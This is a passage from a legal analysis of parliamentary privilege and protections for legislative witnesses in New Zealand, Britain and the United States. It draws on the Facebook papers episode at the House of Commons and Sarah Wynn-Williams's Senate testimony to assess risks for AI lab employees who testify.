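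New Zealand protects a witness against dismissal much less than Australia does. Neither New Zealand Act makes it a specific offence to punish a witness. The House may treat the reprisal as a contempt, but the maximum fine is NZ$1,000, and the 2025 Act removed any power to imprison. When the Ministry of Justice reviewed the power to fine in 2013, it counted two uses in 110 years. A legislature that copied only New Zealand's law would give a lab almost no financial reason to avoid punishing staff who testify.

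The history of the necessity test shows how hard it is to overrule a court by statute. An early draft of the 2014 Act said the purpose of privilege was to enable the House, its committees and its members to carry out their functions. The Legislation Advisory Committee's *Submission on Parliamentary Privilege Bill* warned that someone could use this clause to argue that a privilege was broader than necessary, which would have brought the test back. Parliament rewrote the clause, and the Act bars courts from using a necessity test to decide whether something was for the purposes of, or incidental to, parliamentary business.

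The 2025 Act is milder, providing only that a court's decision "must not be limited to" whether the words or acts were necessary. Read literally, this lets a judge consider necessity along with other factors. The drafters probably did not intend a change, since the Act also reaffirms Parliament's alteration of the law in Leigh. But a lab's lawyers could now make an argument that the 2014 wording ruled out.

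### Standing by earlier evidence

New Zealand's other dispute concerned what people say outside Parliament about their statements in it. In December 1997 Owen Jennings, a member of parliament, attacked Roger Buchanan, a Wool Board official, during a debate about the board's sponsorship of a rugby tour. Two months later, a newspaper reported that Jennings "did not resile" from what he had said. Buchanan sued him over the newspaper remark and won NZ$50,000. The Privy Council in London heard the final appeal and upheld the award in *Jennings v Buchanan* (2004).

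Under the doctrine of effective repetition, a person who affirms outside Parliament what he said inside it may be liable as if he had said it again. Jennings's remark to the newspaper was not defamatory on its own, so Buchanan needed the parliamentary record to show what it meant.

The judges thought this use of the record did not breach article 9, because it proved only which words Jennings had used and did not question his honesty or motives in the House. They also pointed out that a member who repeats a whole speech outside Parliament has no absolute privilege for the repetition, even though a finding that it was false would reflect on the original. They thought a brief affirmation should not have more protection than a full repetition, though it might still have qualified privilege.

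Justice Tipping had dissented when the case was in New Zealand's Court of Appeal. He would have allowed a claim only if the later words were defamatory on their own, since otherwise the court would have to examine the truth of what someone had said in Parliament. He later wrote the judgment against Gow, so he did not simply favour more privilege. In both cases he preferred the test he thought was clearer.

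His line would suit committee witnesses better. The Privy Council expected members of parliament to be careful when reporters pressed them, which politicians should know how to do. An engineer leaving her first hearing may not have that skill, and she may seem to be retracting her evidence if she declines to say whether she stands by it.

Australian senators shared this concern. In 2008 the Senate Committee of Privileges' *134th Report* endorsed Tipping's dissent and concluded that section 16(3) already prevents such claims, because the plaintiff would have to ask a court to draw inferences from parliamentary proceedings. In case an amendment was needed, the committee also set out principles for one. The amendment would protect anyone who referred to or adopted their own earlier words without elaborating on them. The senators wanted it to begin "for the avoidance of doubt", so that nobody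 could read it as an admission that the existing Act was too narrow.

New Zealand's *Parliamentary Privilege Bill* originally gave absolute privilege to the later statement itself. The Ministry of Justice warned that members might then make reckless accusations in the House so that they could safely refer to them outside. The Privileges Committee replaced this privilege with the ban on using parliamentary proceedings to establish liability. The ban is now law, and it requires a court to judge the later statement by its own words.

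Under this rule, an engineer in Wellington can tell a reporter "I stand by what I told the committee", and the lab cannot use the transcript to show that her statement is defamatory. If she adds that a named manager faked the safety tests, the manager can sue her for saying so. The ban on using the transcript also covers claims other than defamation, such as breach of confidence. This is better than the first draft because it protects the evidence without giving witnesses immunity wherever they repeat it.

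### What British witnesses have without a statute

British committee witnesses already have much of the protection that section 16(3) provides. Goffin v Donnelly, an 1881 slander case, gave them absolute privilege by treating them much like witnesses in court. The rule against using their evidence indirectly came later, in Prebble v Television New Zealand (1994), a former minister's defamation case. The Privy Council rejected Mr Justice Hunt's narrow reading of article 9 from the Murphy trials. It held that members and committee witnesses must be able to speak without fear that their words will later be used against them in court, and that section 16(3) stated the true principle. Britain's highest court followed this approach in Hamilton v Al Fayed (2000).

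The Privy Council treated New Zealand and British law on effective repetition as the same. But English judges have since softened the doctrine in a case about committee evidence. In 2011 Lord Triesman, a former chairman of the Football Association, told a House of Commons committee that several football officials had sought favours in return for supporting England's World Cup bid. He later referred to this evidence in an inquiry the association had commissioned, and one of the officials, Worawi Makudi, sued him.

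The Court of Appeal stopped the claim in Makudi v Triesman (2014). It held that article 9 can sometimes cover a later statement if there is a public interest in the repetition and the speaker could foresee, when giving the original evidence, that he would have to speak again. An engineer who answers a safety regulator's questions about her testimony might meet this test, but one who agrees to a newspaper interview probably would not. The decision helps witnesses, but few could apply it without a lawyer, whereas New Zealand's rule is fairly easy to follow.

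British law is also less clear on whether privilege covers informal contact with committees. A witness told the UK Parliament that it was dangerous to assume such contact falls outside proceedings, because committees increasingly hear from people who do not want to appear at a formal hearing. The witness acknowledged that the courts ultimately decide. A lab employee whose first contact is a private call with committee staff would therefore be unwise to count on absolute privilege.

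The Scottish Parliament has a narrower rule. Its founding statute gives absolute privilege to statements in its proceedings only "for the purposes of the law of defamation", as the official note *Purpose and Effect* explains. That would protect an engineer from a manager's defamation suit, but not from a claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement. For lab staff, the confidentiality claim may well be the more likely one.

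Britain has a stronger law on reprisals than New Zealand. In 1892 the House of Commons admonished directors of the Cambrian Railways for dismissing a stationmaster who had given evidence to a committee about railway workers' hours. The same year, Parliament passed the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act, which makes it an offence to threaten, punish or injure someone for giving evidence to a committee of either House. The maximum prison term is three months.

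Unlike the Australian Act, the 1892 Act also lets a court that convicts an employer order it to compensate the witness for lost wages or the loss of her position. But she can get this compensation only if somebody prosecutes the employer and secures a conviction.

Two other limits would affect lab staff. The 1892 Act does not protect evidence given in bad faith, so a lab could question the witness's motives at trial. The Act also refers to evidence already given, so a lab that dismissed an engineer for accepting an invitation to testify, before she had said anything, could argue that the Act did not apply. The Australian offence covers evidence that someone proposes to give. A better law would combine that wording with the British power to award compensation.

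### The debate over codification

British parliamentarians have studied the question closely twice and reached different conclusions. In 1999 a joint committee of both Houses, chaired by the judge Lord Nicholls, recommended codifying privilege in a Parliamentary Privileges Act, which would have defined proceedings in Parliament in much the same way as Australia had. The committee thought an immunity as strong as article 9's should have clear boundaries and cover only activities that justified it.

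Successive governments did not introduce the code, and in 2013 a second joint committee, chaired by Lord Brabazon, decided that a comprehensive code was unnecessary. By then the judges in Chaytor had refused to let members use privilege to escape prosecution over false expenses claims, which suggested that the courts could set sensible limits on privilege without a statute. The committee valued the flexibility of the existing law and wanted legislation only as a last resort, to resolve real uncertainty or stop the courts from seriously eroding Parliament's control of its own affairs.

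Britain has not changed its approach since. Fowles (2026), in *A Practical Guide to United Kingdom Parliamentary Privilege in Judicial Review Proceedings*, still describes the law as consisting of article 9 and "exclusive cognisance", the principle that each House controls its own affairs.

The two sides sometimes argue about different kinds of statute. A complete code would replace the old law, and the Ministry of Justice in Wellington feared that it would freeze privilege in its current form. Section 16 and its New Zealand copy leave article 9 in force and spell out only part of its effect, so a judge can still protect something the drafters did not foresee. Most objections to a code therefore have less force against short statutes like these.

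The strongest argument for such a statute is that witnesses cannot wait for the courts to settle what is protected. The Clerk of the New Zealand Parliament described confusion about which activities were proceedings in Parliament. Courts had included party caucus meetings but excluded the advice that officials gave ministers. Parliament can correct a ruling, but New Zealand took almost three years to reverse Leigh and ten to reverse Jennings, and the rulings applied to anyone who spoke in the meantime.

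Opponents reply that every new definition gives judges more words to interpret. The Ministry of Justice warned that legislation might lead courts to scrutinise privilege more closely, and the Queensland judges' attempt to narrow section 16 in 1996 supports that warning. But the Murphy trials, Jennings and Leigh all arose where no such statute applied. Judges will interpret privilege with or without a statute, and by passing one the legislature can at least explain what it means.

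A badly chosen provision can do harm, as Britain found with the Defamation Act 1996, which let a person waive privilege in a defamation case even though the privilege belongs to Parliament. The provision allowed Neil Hamilton, a former member, to continue a lawsuit that privilege would otherwise have stopped. Both joint committees recommended repealing it, and Parliament repealed it in 2015. If a similar waiver covered committee witnesses, a lab might press a departing engineer to sign one as part of her severance agreement.

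The loss of evidence is a more serious objection. The Ministry of Justice pointed out that if briefings had absolute privilege, a government department could not use one to prove misconduct by the official who wrote it. An AI regulator might be unable to dismiss an employee who had misled a minister about a safety incident, if the minister had wanted the briefing for answering a question in the House. The House could punish the official for contempt, but in New Zealand the penalty might be a fine of NZ$1,000.

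British courts have also used material that section 16(3) would probably exclude. In 1994 campaigners challenged the government's decision to help pay for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. Evidence that a minister and an official had given to Commons committees helped show that the aid was unlawful. The 1999 committee wanted to keep such cases possible, so it proposed letting courts use parliamentary statements when reviewing government decisions, as long as nobody alleged that the speaker had been dishonest.

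An exception of that kind would take very little protection away from a lab witness. A court could consider what a minister had told a committee about approving a model, but the engineer's evidence still couldn't be used in any claim against her. The exception would not help a hospital that wanted to use an executive's testimony in a suit against the lab, because no government decision would be at issue.

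## The Facebook papers in the House of Commons, 2018

In November 2018 a House of Commons committee obtained confidential Facebook documents despite a California court order, and two weeks later it published many of them. British privilege protected the committee completely but did much less for Ted Kramer, the American businessman who handed the documents over. In 2021 Facebook was still pursuing him in California. Kramer was suing Facebook and had never worked there, but a lab engineer who gave her employer's files to a foreign parliament could face similar trouble at home.

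### The lawsuit and the secrecy orders

Kramer's company, Six4Three, made an app called Pikinis that searched Facebook for photos of people in swimsuits. The app needed data about users' friends, and in 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop giving most developers this data. Six4Three sued in San Mateo County, California, in April 2015. It argued that Facebook had attracted developers with promises of data that it secretly planned to withdraw.

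During the lawsuit, Facebook had to give Six4Three's lawyers many internal documents. To stop these from spreading, the court approved a protective order that both sides had agreed to. The California Court of Appeal's *Six4Three, LLC v. Facebook, Inc* (2020) explains how the order worked. Facebook could label a document Confidential, which let the lawyers show it to Kramer but not to outsiders, or Highly Confidential, which barred them from showing it even to him. If the lawyers objected to a label, Facebook had 20 days to ask the court to uphold it. The lawyers apparently never objected to the labels on the documents at issue.

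In May 2018 the lawyers filed more than 200 exhibits, many of them copies of these documents, to oppose Facebook executives' attempt to have the claims against them dismissed. After a hearing in October, Judge V. Raymond Swope struck out all or part of 182 exhibits, mostly as irrelevant, and sealed 22 others and parts of four more. The protective order, not the sealing order, prevented Kramer from giving Facebook's documents to anyone else. The sealing order only kept the public from reading the sealed exhibits in the court's files.

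### How the committee obtained the documents

The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (the DCMS Committee), chaired by Damian Collins, was investigating disinformation and Facebook's handling of personal data. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had repeatedly refused to answer the committee's questions in person.

The most detailed account of what followed is Six4Three's *Plaintiff’s Brief in Response to November 20, 2018 Order* (2018), which relies heavily on Kramer's sworn statement. In May and August 2018, Kramer met Carole Cadwalladr, a Guardian reporter, who offered to raise the case with Collins. On 1 October, Kramer emailed Collins a summary of the public allegations. Collins asked for documents on 3 November. Kramer replied that the protective order covered them and that he would have to notify Facebook if Collins ordered him to produce them. He later refused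 a formal request from the committee's clerk.

On 17 November Kramer told Cadwalladr that he was about to visit London on business, and sent her the address of his hotel. The committee issued its order on 19 November, the day he arrived, and gave him until 5 pm the next day. Six4Three's lawyers told the committee that he could not comply, and alerted Facebook. Facebook went to the California court, which on 20 November barred anyone from releasing unredacted copies and warned that disobedience would be contempt of court, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

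The next morning the Serjeant at Arms, an officer of the Commons, delivered a second order to Kramer at his hotel, with a deadline of 11 am. Kramer ignored it, and the committee reported him to the House for possible contempt.

Kramer then went to Parliament without consulting a lawyer. He says that Collins and his staff kept him in Collins's office for two hours and told him that he was in contempt and could be fined or imprisoned. He says he was unsure whether he could leave. He panicked, searched a folder on his laptop, copied files with relevant-looking names to a USB drive without opening them, and gave the drive to Collins.

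He should not have had some of those files. His lawyers had stored Highly Confidential documents in an online account that belonged to Six4Three, and the account had saved copies to his laptop. The lawyers had discovered two days earlier that he had access to the account, but did not know about the copies. On 23 November they learned of the handover and urged the committee to return the documents unread. Collins replied that he had already looked at them.

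### The decision to publish

On 25 November Richard Allan, Facebook's head of policy in Europe, wrote to Collins denying Six4Three's allegations. He asked the committee to wait for guidance from the California court, according to DIGIT. Collins said publicly that privilege allowed the committee to publish the papers, according to Fortune (2018).

The committee published 250 pages on 5 December and released more on 18 February 2019, according to the UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* page. Bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove* (2018) reports that Facebook complained the emails were out of context. The complaint was reasonable, because Six4Three's lawyers had picked documents that helped their case, Kramer had copied whatever he could find by file name, and the committee had then made its own selection. Facebook could publish other emails in reply, but that would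 reveal more of its secrets.

The DCMS Committee defended its decision in *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, the final report of its inquiry. It called obtaining the documents "unusual, but lawful", and argued that they bore directly on the privacy issues it had been examining for 18 months. It also thought they would interest regulators. Britain's Information Commissioner and Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed.

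The documents support the committee's case. Allan had told its members that Facebook did not want users to be surprised by how it used their data. The emails showed that Facebook had exempted selected apps from its new restrictions on friends' data, and in November 2013 it was managing 5,200 such exemptions. Another email from that year contained a proposal to tell developers to spend US$250,000 a year on advertising to keep their access. Members could hardly have learned this by questioning Facebook's executives, who had no reason to volunteer it.

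The committee limited the disclosure mainly by choosing which documents to publish, but it was less careful about names. Its final report names employees who wrote emails, names business customers such as the Royal Bank of Canada, and quotes Facebook's standard contract for exempted apps. In a related matter, the committee agreed to a request from the Information Commissioner's office not to name three senior Facebook managers. Facebook had no right to insist that other names be withheld.

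A committee publishing an AI lab's documents would need to redact more, because the Facebook emails were mostly about business strategy, whereas a lab's incident logs might show an attacker how to get past its security. The committee could also remove the names of junior engineers, who may have written the messages without any say in the decision.

### What privilege protected

Andrew Kennon, a former senior Commons official who had advised committees on their powers, assessed the episode a few days after the handover. Kennon (2018) explained in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* that British courts would not interfere if the committee published the documents as evidence for its inquiry. Nobody could ask a judge to decide whether the committee had needed them.

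Privilege still depended on proper procedure. Kennon thought a challenge might succeed if the committee's minutes did not show that the full committee had agreed to publication at a formal meeting. Collins would therefore have been unwise to release the papers on his own authority. Kennon also noted that committees do not normally republish material produced for another audience unless they rely on it heavily in a report, as the DCMS Committee did with the Facebook papers.

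If Six4Three had sued in England, the committee could not have sought the papers, because the Commons has a self-imposed sub judice rule under which it avoids discussing cases still before British courts. The rule did not cover a case in California. Many of the main AI labs are American, so a British committee could again obtain documents from a foreign lawsuit that it would not seek in a domestic one.

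Facebook had no effective way to contest the committee's order. The protective order assumed that Facebook would challenge any demand for its documents in the jurisdiction the demand came from. But the committee told Six4Three's lawyers that its orders could not be appealed and that there was no procedure for responding to them. Facebook could only try to persuade the committee, and according to Kramer, Collins said on 21 November that he had heard nothing from the company since the first order. A lab in that position should write to the committee immediately, offer a redacted version and explain which details would be dangerous to publish.

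Privilege probably protected Kramer too, but only in Britain. Article 9 should have defeated any claim in England over the handover, but Facebook was already in court with him in California, where article 9 does not apply.

### How the California court treated Kramer and his lawyers

Judge Swope was angry with Kramer and his lawyers. "What has happened here is unconscionable," he told them at a hearing, according to Fortune (2018). He said they should not have served needs outside the lawsuit when a court order forbade it. He also ordered Kramer to hand over his laptop.

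The lawyers argued in their brief that Kramer had faced an impossible choice between breaking British law and disobeying the California court, and that American courts should give some weight to other countries' laws. They did not defend what he had done. Their main precedent, which was also the closest they found to his case, offered him limited help. In a 1987 case about French aircraft companies, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosure did not stop American courts from ordering the companies to produce evidence. By the same reasoning, British law might not excuse Kramer for disclosing documents in defiance of the California court.

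Facebook did not believe that the committee had forced Kramer to hand over the documents. According to *Facebook's pursuit of app developer who leaked company documents continues* (Miller, 2020), the company accused him and his legal team of organising a campaign to get the documents to politicians, regulators and reporters, and then of concealing it. It asked for a forensic search of his devices and accounts for 61 names, and for permission to question him again, along with his former lawyers. The search would have covered journalists, regulators and politicians, so other people who had spoken to Kramer in confidence had reason to worry.

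Kramer's side admitted speaking to officials and journalists but denied giving them confidential material before the handover. They said 21 months of litigation about the leak had already cost far more than any damages Facebook could win over the ten exhibits they said were at issue. By then, Swope had withdrawn from the case after Kramer's lawyers challenged him. His successor, Judge Gerald Buchwald, let the investigation continue in July 2021 and brought in a special master, a court-appointed official, to handle disputes about questioning Kramer, according to Miller (2021), in *Facebook's pursuit of app developer who leaked documents to UK gets special*.

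Facebook had asked the court to punish Six4Three by imposing financial penalties and dismissing its lawsuit, and had threatened contempt proceedings. No court appears to have found Kramer or his lawyers in contempt. In 2022 the trial court threw out Six4Three's claims for unrelated reasons, and in March 2025 an appeal court upheld that ruling. It also upheld an award of US$683,417.50 for the defendants' legal fees, which arose from their motions to dismiss the claims, not from the leak. The California Supreme Court refused to hear the case that June, and in September Six4Three asked the US Supreme Court to review it in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025).

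Goldman (2025), in *Section 230 Protects Facebook's Decision to Cut Off Sketchy App's API Access*, concluded that the leaked material hurt Facebook but did not help Six4Three. Kramer spent years answering questions about the handover, and his company still lost its lawsuit.

### Whether compulsion helped Kramer

Kramer's main excuse in California, that the committee had compelled him, was weaker than it sounded, partly because he had approached Collins first. His email of 4 November could be read as a warning that he could not help or as a hint that Collins should issue an order. He refused several times afterwards, which supports his account. But he also took the laptop to Collins's office, although nobody had the power to make him go there.

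The committee could not have done much to Kramer either. Kennon pointed out that the Commons had last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and that it would need legislation to revive these powers. He thought it inconceivable that any official had permission to threaten Kramer with them. Yet the committee's letter to Six4Three's lawyers listed fines and imprisonment among the punishments the House had used, adding only that the House had used its powers sparingly in modern times. A British lawyer could probably have told Kramer that the worst he faced was a formal reprimand and some bad publicity.

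Someone who answers a request rather than an order has an even weaker excuse. In September 2019 the US House Judiciary Committee wrote to Six4Three asking for all the documents Facebook had produced in the case. The California Court of Appeal held that the letter was not a legal order, so Six4Three could refuse without penalty. If Kramer had sent the documents anyway, he could not have claimed that Congress forced him to break the protective order.

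A lab employee might ask a foreign committee for a summons in the hope that it will satisfy her confidentiality agreement. If the lab then sues her at home, its lawyers will want to know whether she requested the summons and what the committee could have done if she had ignored it. She should get advice from a lawyer in each country before she hands anything over.

### Whether publication ended the legal protection

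The protective order did not cover information in the public domain, but another clause kept a labelled document confidential until Facebook withdrew the label or missed its deadline to defend it, or the court removed it. The Court of Appeal quoted both clauses and seemed to think the second prevailed. Kramer's side could therefore still have breached the order if they had shared copies of emails that anyone could download from Parliament's website.

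Newspapers and competitors were not parties to the protective order, so it did not stop them from using what the committee had published. Facebook had probably lost any trade secrets in the published pages. But it could still argue that the documents the committee held back were secret, and the protective order still applied to them. A lab in Facebook's position should therefore keep negotiating with a committee after the first release.

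Six4Three could have tried to make the documents public without defying anyone, by challenging Facebook's labels in court. News organisations had already asked the court to unseal some of the filings, but it had rejected their requests as premature. The Court of Appeal said it did not assume the sealing order was justified in full. In January 2019 another court unsealed 135 pages of Facebook documents about its profits from transactions with children, after the news organisation Reveal took legal action. Going to court is slower than giving documents to a committee, and it may fail, but it does not expose anyone to contempt.

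### Kennon's worry about Parliament's powers

Kennon saw the handover as proof that the Commons' powers to obtain evidence could work in practice. But he feared the episode might weaken the case for those powers in the long term, and wrote that it did "not feel like a good precedent". He linked it to a recent controversy in which Lord Hain had used his freedom of speech in the House of Lords to name a businessman despite a court injunction. Parliament is more likely to lose a privilege if the public comes to see it as a way around the courts.

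The more immediate problem was that witnesses could ignore the Commons. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum, refused to give evidence to the same committee, and the House had no effective way to make him. In the DCMS Committee's *Chair comments on the Dominic Cummings Matter of Privilege*, Collins said that the existing powers had been "tested to their limits and found wanting", and called for new ones in statute.

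The Commons Privileges Committee later drafted a bill to make it a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, to ignore a summons from the Speaker without a reasonable excuse. The bill would strengthen committees, but it could also help witnesses like Kramer. Under it, he could have argued that a foreign court's order was a reasonable excuse, and a judge rather than the committee's chair would have decided. If he had lost, he would have had much stronger evidence of compulsion to show the court in California.

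## Sarah Wynn-Williams before the US Senate

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified about the company to a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025, four weeks after an arbitrator ordered her not to criticise the company. She spoke to a legislature in the country where she had worked for Facebook, whereas Ted Kramer had given the company's documents to a foreign parliament. Her position was close to that of an AI lab employee who has signed a non-disparagement clause and is invited to testify before Congress.

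### The severance agreement

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on public policy at Facebook, now called Meta, from 2011 until the company fired her on 24 August 2017. She says this happened while she was gathering evidence that her supervisor, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time found she had made misleading and unfounded allegations.

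Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a federal court in California, quotes its main terms. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or her departure. The clause allowed good-faith opinions in her later work, as long as they were not disparaging. Facebook promised not to disparage her either. Another clause sent disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge.

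The two sides disagree about how freely she signed. She says she needed to keep her health insurance because she was still recovering from life-threatening complications of childbirth. She also wanted to be reimbursed for more than US$300,000 in business expenses, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. Meta told the court that she agreed to arbitrate when she accepted a US$780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Both accounts could be true, since a person may accept a large payment partly because she cannot afford to refuse it. Lab employees who leave with unvested equity and a family to insure could face a similar choice.

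### The emergency award

In April 2024 Wynn-Williams sent a 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. It alleged, among other things, that the company had given false testimony to Congress at least three times. Macmillan planned to publish her memoir, *Careless People*, on 11 March 2025.

Meta's lawyers wrote to Macmillan on 6 March, warning that the book might contain false statements. The next day they instead began an arbitration under the severance agreement. This helped Meta because truth is a defence to defamation but not to a claim for breaking a promise to stay silent. Meta has never sued Wynn-Williams for defamation, according to her complaint.

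The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, can appoint an emergency arbitrator before choosing the one who will decide the whole case. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March, which Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old personnel records, although it had other ways to reach her. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Gowen found Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an urgent order.

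Gowen's interim award of 12 March barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book and from making or repeating comments of the kind the agreement prohibited. It applied "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". It also ordered her to retract earlier comments where she could. Gowen had no power over Macmillan, which had not signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

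Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes Gowen's finding that Meta was likely to win its contract claim. His order applied to true statements as well as false ones, so it did not establish that the book was false. Meta overstated his decision when it said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published" (Fortune, 2025).

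### Whether the award covers testimony

The award prohibited critical comments to "any person or entity", which would ordinarily include a senator. It made an exception for anything that sections 4 and 9 of the severance agreement permitted. Section 9 contains the non-disparagement clause. The part of section 4 that Wynn-Williams quotes concerns claims by government agencies and prevents her from receiving money from them. The exception may protect some communication with government, but a congressional committee is not usually called an agency.

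She asked Gowen to cancel the award on 18 March, and he refused on 31 March. According to Wynn-Williams's motion, he suggested that she could not hold "informal discussions" with American or European legislators because nothing would stop them or their aides from "parroting" her allegations to the public or promoting her book.

The word "informal" implies that she could still testify formally. But the reasoning does not support this distinction well, because a televised hearing spreads an allegation much further than a private conversation does. The distinction is also impractical. Committee staff normally talk to a potential witness before deciding whether to call her and what to ask. A lab engineer who could testify but could not have that conversation might never be called.

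Nine days after Gowen's second ruling, Wynn-Williams appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. The hearing concerned Meta's foreign relations and what the company had told Congress about them. She told the senators that "the American people deserve to know the truth". According to Wynn-Williams's complaint, Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony.

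Meta does not appear to have made a claim based specifically on the testimony. It has asked the arbitrator for US$50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, as well as compensatory and punitive damages and some of her income from the book. The US$50,000 is liquidated damages, normally a sum set by the contract so that the employer need not prove any loss. On its face, the clause could cover statements to senators. But her filings describe the later sanctions requests in detail, and those requests concern literary festivals and conferences.

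She has therefore apparently not been penalized for her testimony so far, but she had no clear assurance of that when she gave it. Her complaint says she has declined other invitations to speak because of the award, including from the British and European parliaments.

### The sanctions requests

In March 2026 Meta asked a second arbitrator, now handling the main case, to penalise Wynn-Williams for several appearances in Britain. It wanted US$1,500 for each alleged violation, its legal fees and any income she earned from the events. She says she spoke only about subjects such as artificial intelligence and digital warfare, and had told the organisers beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or her book. Meta pointed out that other people at the events had mentioned the book, sold it or held up a copy.

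The arbitrator did not rule on the request. According to her motion, he said in April that she would probably violate the award by appearing at an event where she should know that the book would be on sale and that her presence would encourage sales. When her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay literary festival in Wales, he declined to say and told her to do what she thought appropriate.

She went to the festival on 31 May and sat on a panel without speaking. Carole Cadwalladr, the reporter who had put Kramer in touch with the House of Commons committee, was also on the panel. On 12 June Meta asked for further sanctions, arguing that publicity about her silence had increased sales. According to the motion, Meta told the BBC that the restriction was "an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone". This is only partly right, because the arbitrator acted at Meta's request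 and Meta chose to seek penalties.

Wynn-Williams's account of the arbitration comes mostly from her own filings. Arbitrations are usually private, and Meta might describe the events differently. But both sides agree that the award exists, and Insurance Journal worked from a copy that Meta had published.

### The federal lawsuit

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in the federal court for the Northern District of California (ABC News, *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'*, 26 June 2026). She asked the court to cancel the interim award and stop the arbitration. In July Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired her hearing, wrote a letter about the dispute, but it does not bind the court or the arbitrator.

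Her first argument relies on the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government. Meta is a private company, so she must show that the state is involved. Her lawyers point to the enforcement of the award, because only a court can enforce an arbitrator's orders. They argue that no American court could have banned a person's future statements without first deciding that those particular statements were unlawful. If so, an arbitrator who can grant only what a court could grant would have exceeded his powers.

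Wynn-Williams's free-speech argument is harder to make because she signed the agreement. In Cohen v Cowles Media (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers for damages after they broke a promise to keep his name secret. In her motion, she accepts that people can give up free-speech rights by contract, but argues that Meta must prove with clear evidence that she did so knowingly and voluntarily. Even if she wins this argument against the award, Meta could still seek damages for what she has already said. A lab engineer who defeated an order to stay silent might likewise still owe her employer money.

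Wynn-Williams also relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people in sexual harassment disputes avoid arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute arose. The harassment she alleges happened before she signed, but she says the relevant dispute is about her disclosures, which began years later. She also says Meta should be held to its 2018 announcement that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate harassment claims. Neither argument would help an engineer whose disclosures concern only a safety incident.

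The complaint also alleges that the agreement involved unfair labour practices under federal law, an argument that might be more useful to lab staff. That law generally does not protect supervisors, which is probably why the complaint stresses that Wynn-Williams needed approval for hiring and budgets. Engineers who manage nobody could more easily show that the law covers them.

The court heard the case on 20 August but does not appear to have ruled on her requests by early December. The second arbitrator had scheduled a hearing for October, and its outcome does not appear to be public. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still living under the restrictions. It quoted her Guardian essay from the week before, in which she wrote that she was scared and had begun to censor herself.

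### What protects witnesses before Congress

Senators who repeated Wynn-Williams's allegations in the hearing were immune from lawsuits over those statements. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In Gravel v United States (1972), the Supreme Court extended this protection to members' aides when they help with legislative work, but the clause does not protect witnesses.

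Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, copied the company's internal documents, and two members of Congress later obtained some of them. The company subpoenaed the members to try to recover the documents and find out how they had got them. In Brown & Williamson v Williams (1995), a federal appeal court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the members from the subpoenas. The clause gave Williams no immunity, and the company was already suing him in Kentucky. In Australia he could at least have argued that he copied the documents to give them to Parliament.

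Under the common law that most American states follow, a witness in a legislative hearing has absolute privilege against defamation claims for statements that have some relation to the subject of the hearing. California's Civil Code has a similar rule. If Kaplan had sued Wynn-Williams for defamation over her testimony, she would very probably have won without having to prove that it was true.

The US privilege for congressional witnesses protects less than section 16 of Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987. It generally bars claims based on the testimony but lets lawyers use the same testimony for other purposes. If Meta sued Wynn-Williams over her book, its lawyers could try to use her Senate testimony to show ill will or point out contradictions, which Australian courts would not allow.

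Congress can also give a witness limited immunity. If she refuses to answer because the answer might incriminate her, a committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask a judge to order her to answer. Prosecutors then cannot use her answers, or evidence they derive from them, against her in a criminal case, except one for an offence such as perjury. An engineer who had copied logs without permission might want such an order, but it would not stop her lab from suing her.

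Federal criminal law also punishes some attempts to interfere with witnesses. Obstructing a congressional inquiry corruptly or by threats normally carries a maximum sentence of five years. Intimidating or corruptly persuading a person in order to prevent or influence her testimony to Congress carries a maximum of 20 years. Both maximums are far higher than the six months in Australia's 1987 Act.

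A prosecutor would still have trouble applying these offences to a company that enforces a contract. Meta could reply that it believed the agreement was valid and wanted to stop a book. The law also exempts genuine legal services in connection with a proceeding. The case would be stronger against a lab that learned of a hearing and threatened to sue an engineer unless she cancelled her appearance.

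The retaliation offence has a gap that affects employees more directly. One part protects people who testify to Congress, but it covers only physical injury, damage to tangible property, and threats of either. Another part covers harm to a person's job or livelihood, but only if she gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. An engineer who lost her job for telling senators about a failed safety test would probably fall outside both parts, whereas Australia's section 12 offence would cover her dismissal.

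Some whistleblower laws fill part of this gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a member or committee of Congress. It might cover an engineer whose lab had lied to investors about an incident, but it would not protect her just because the incident was dangerous.

### Contract claims over testimony

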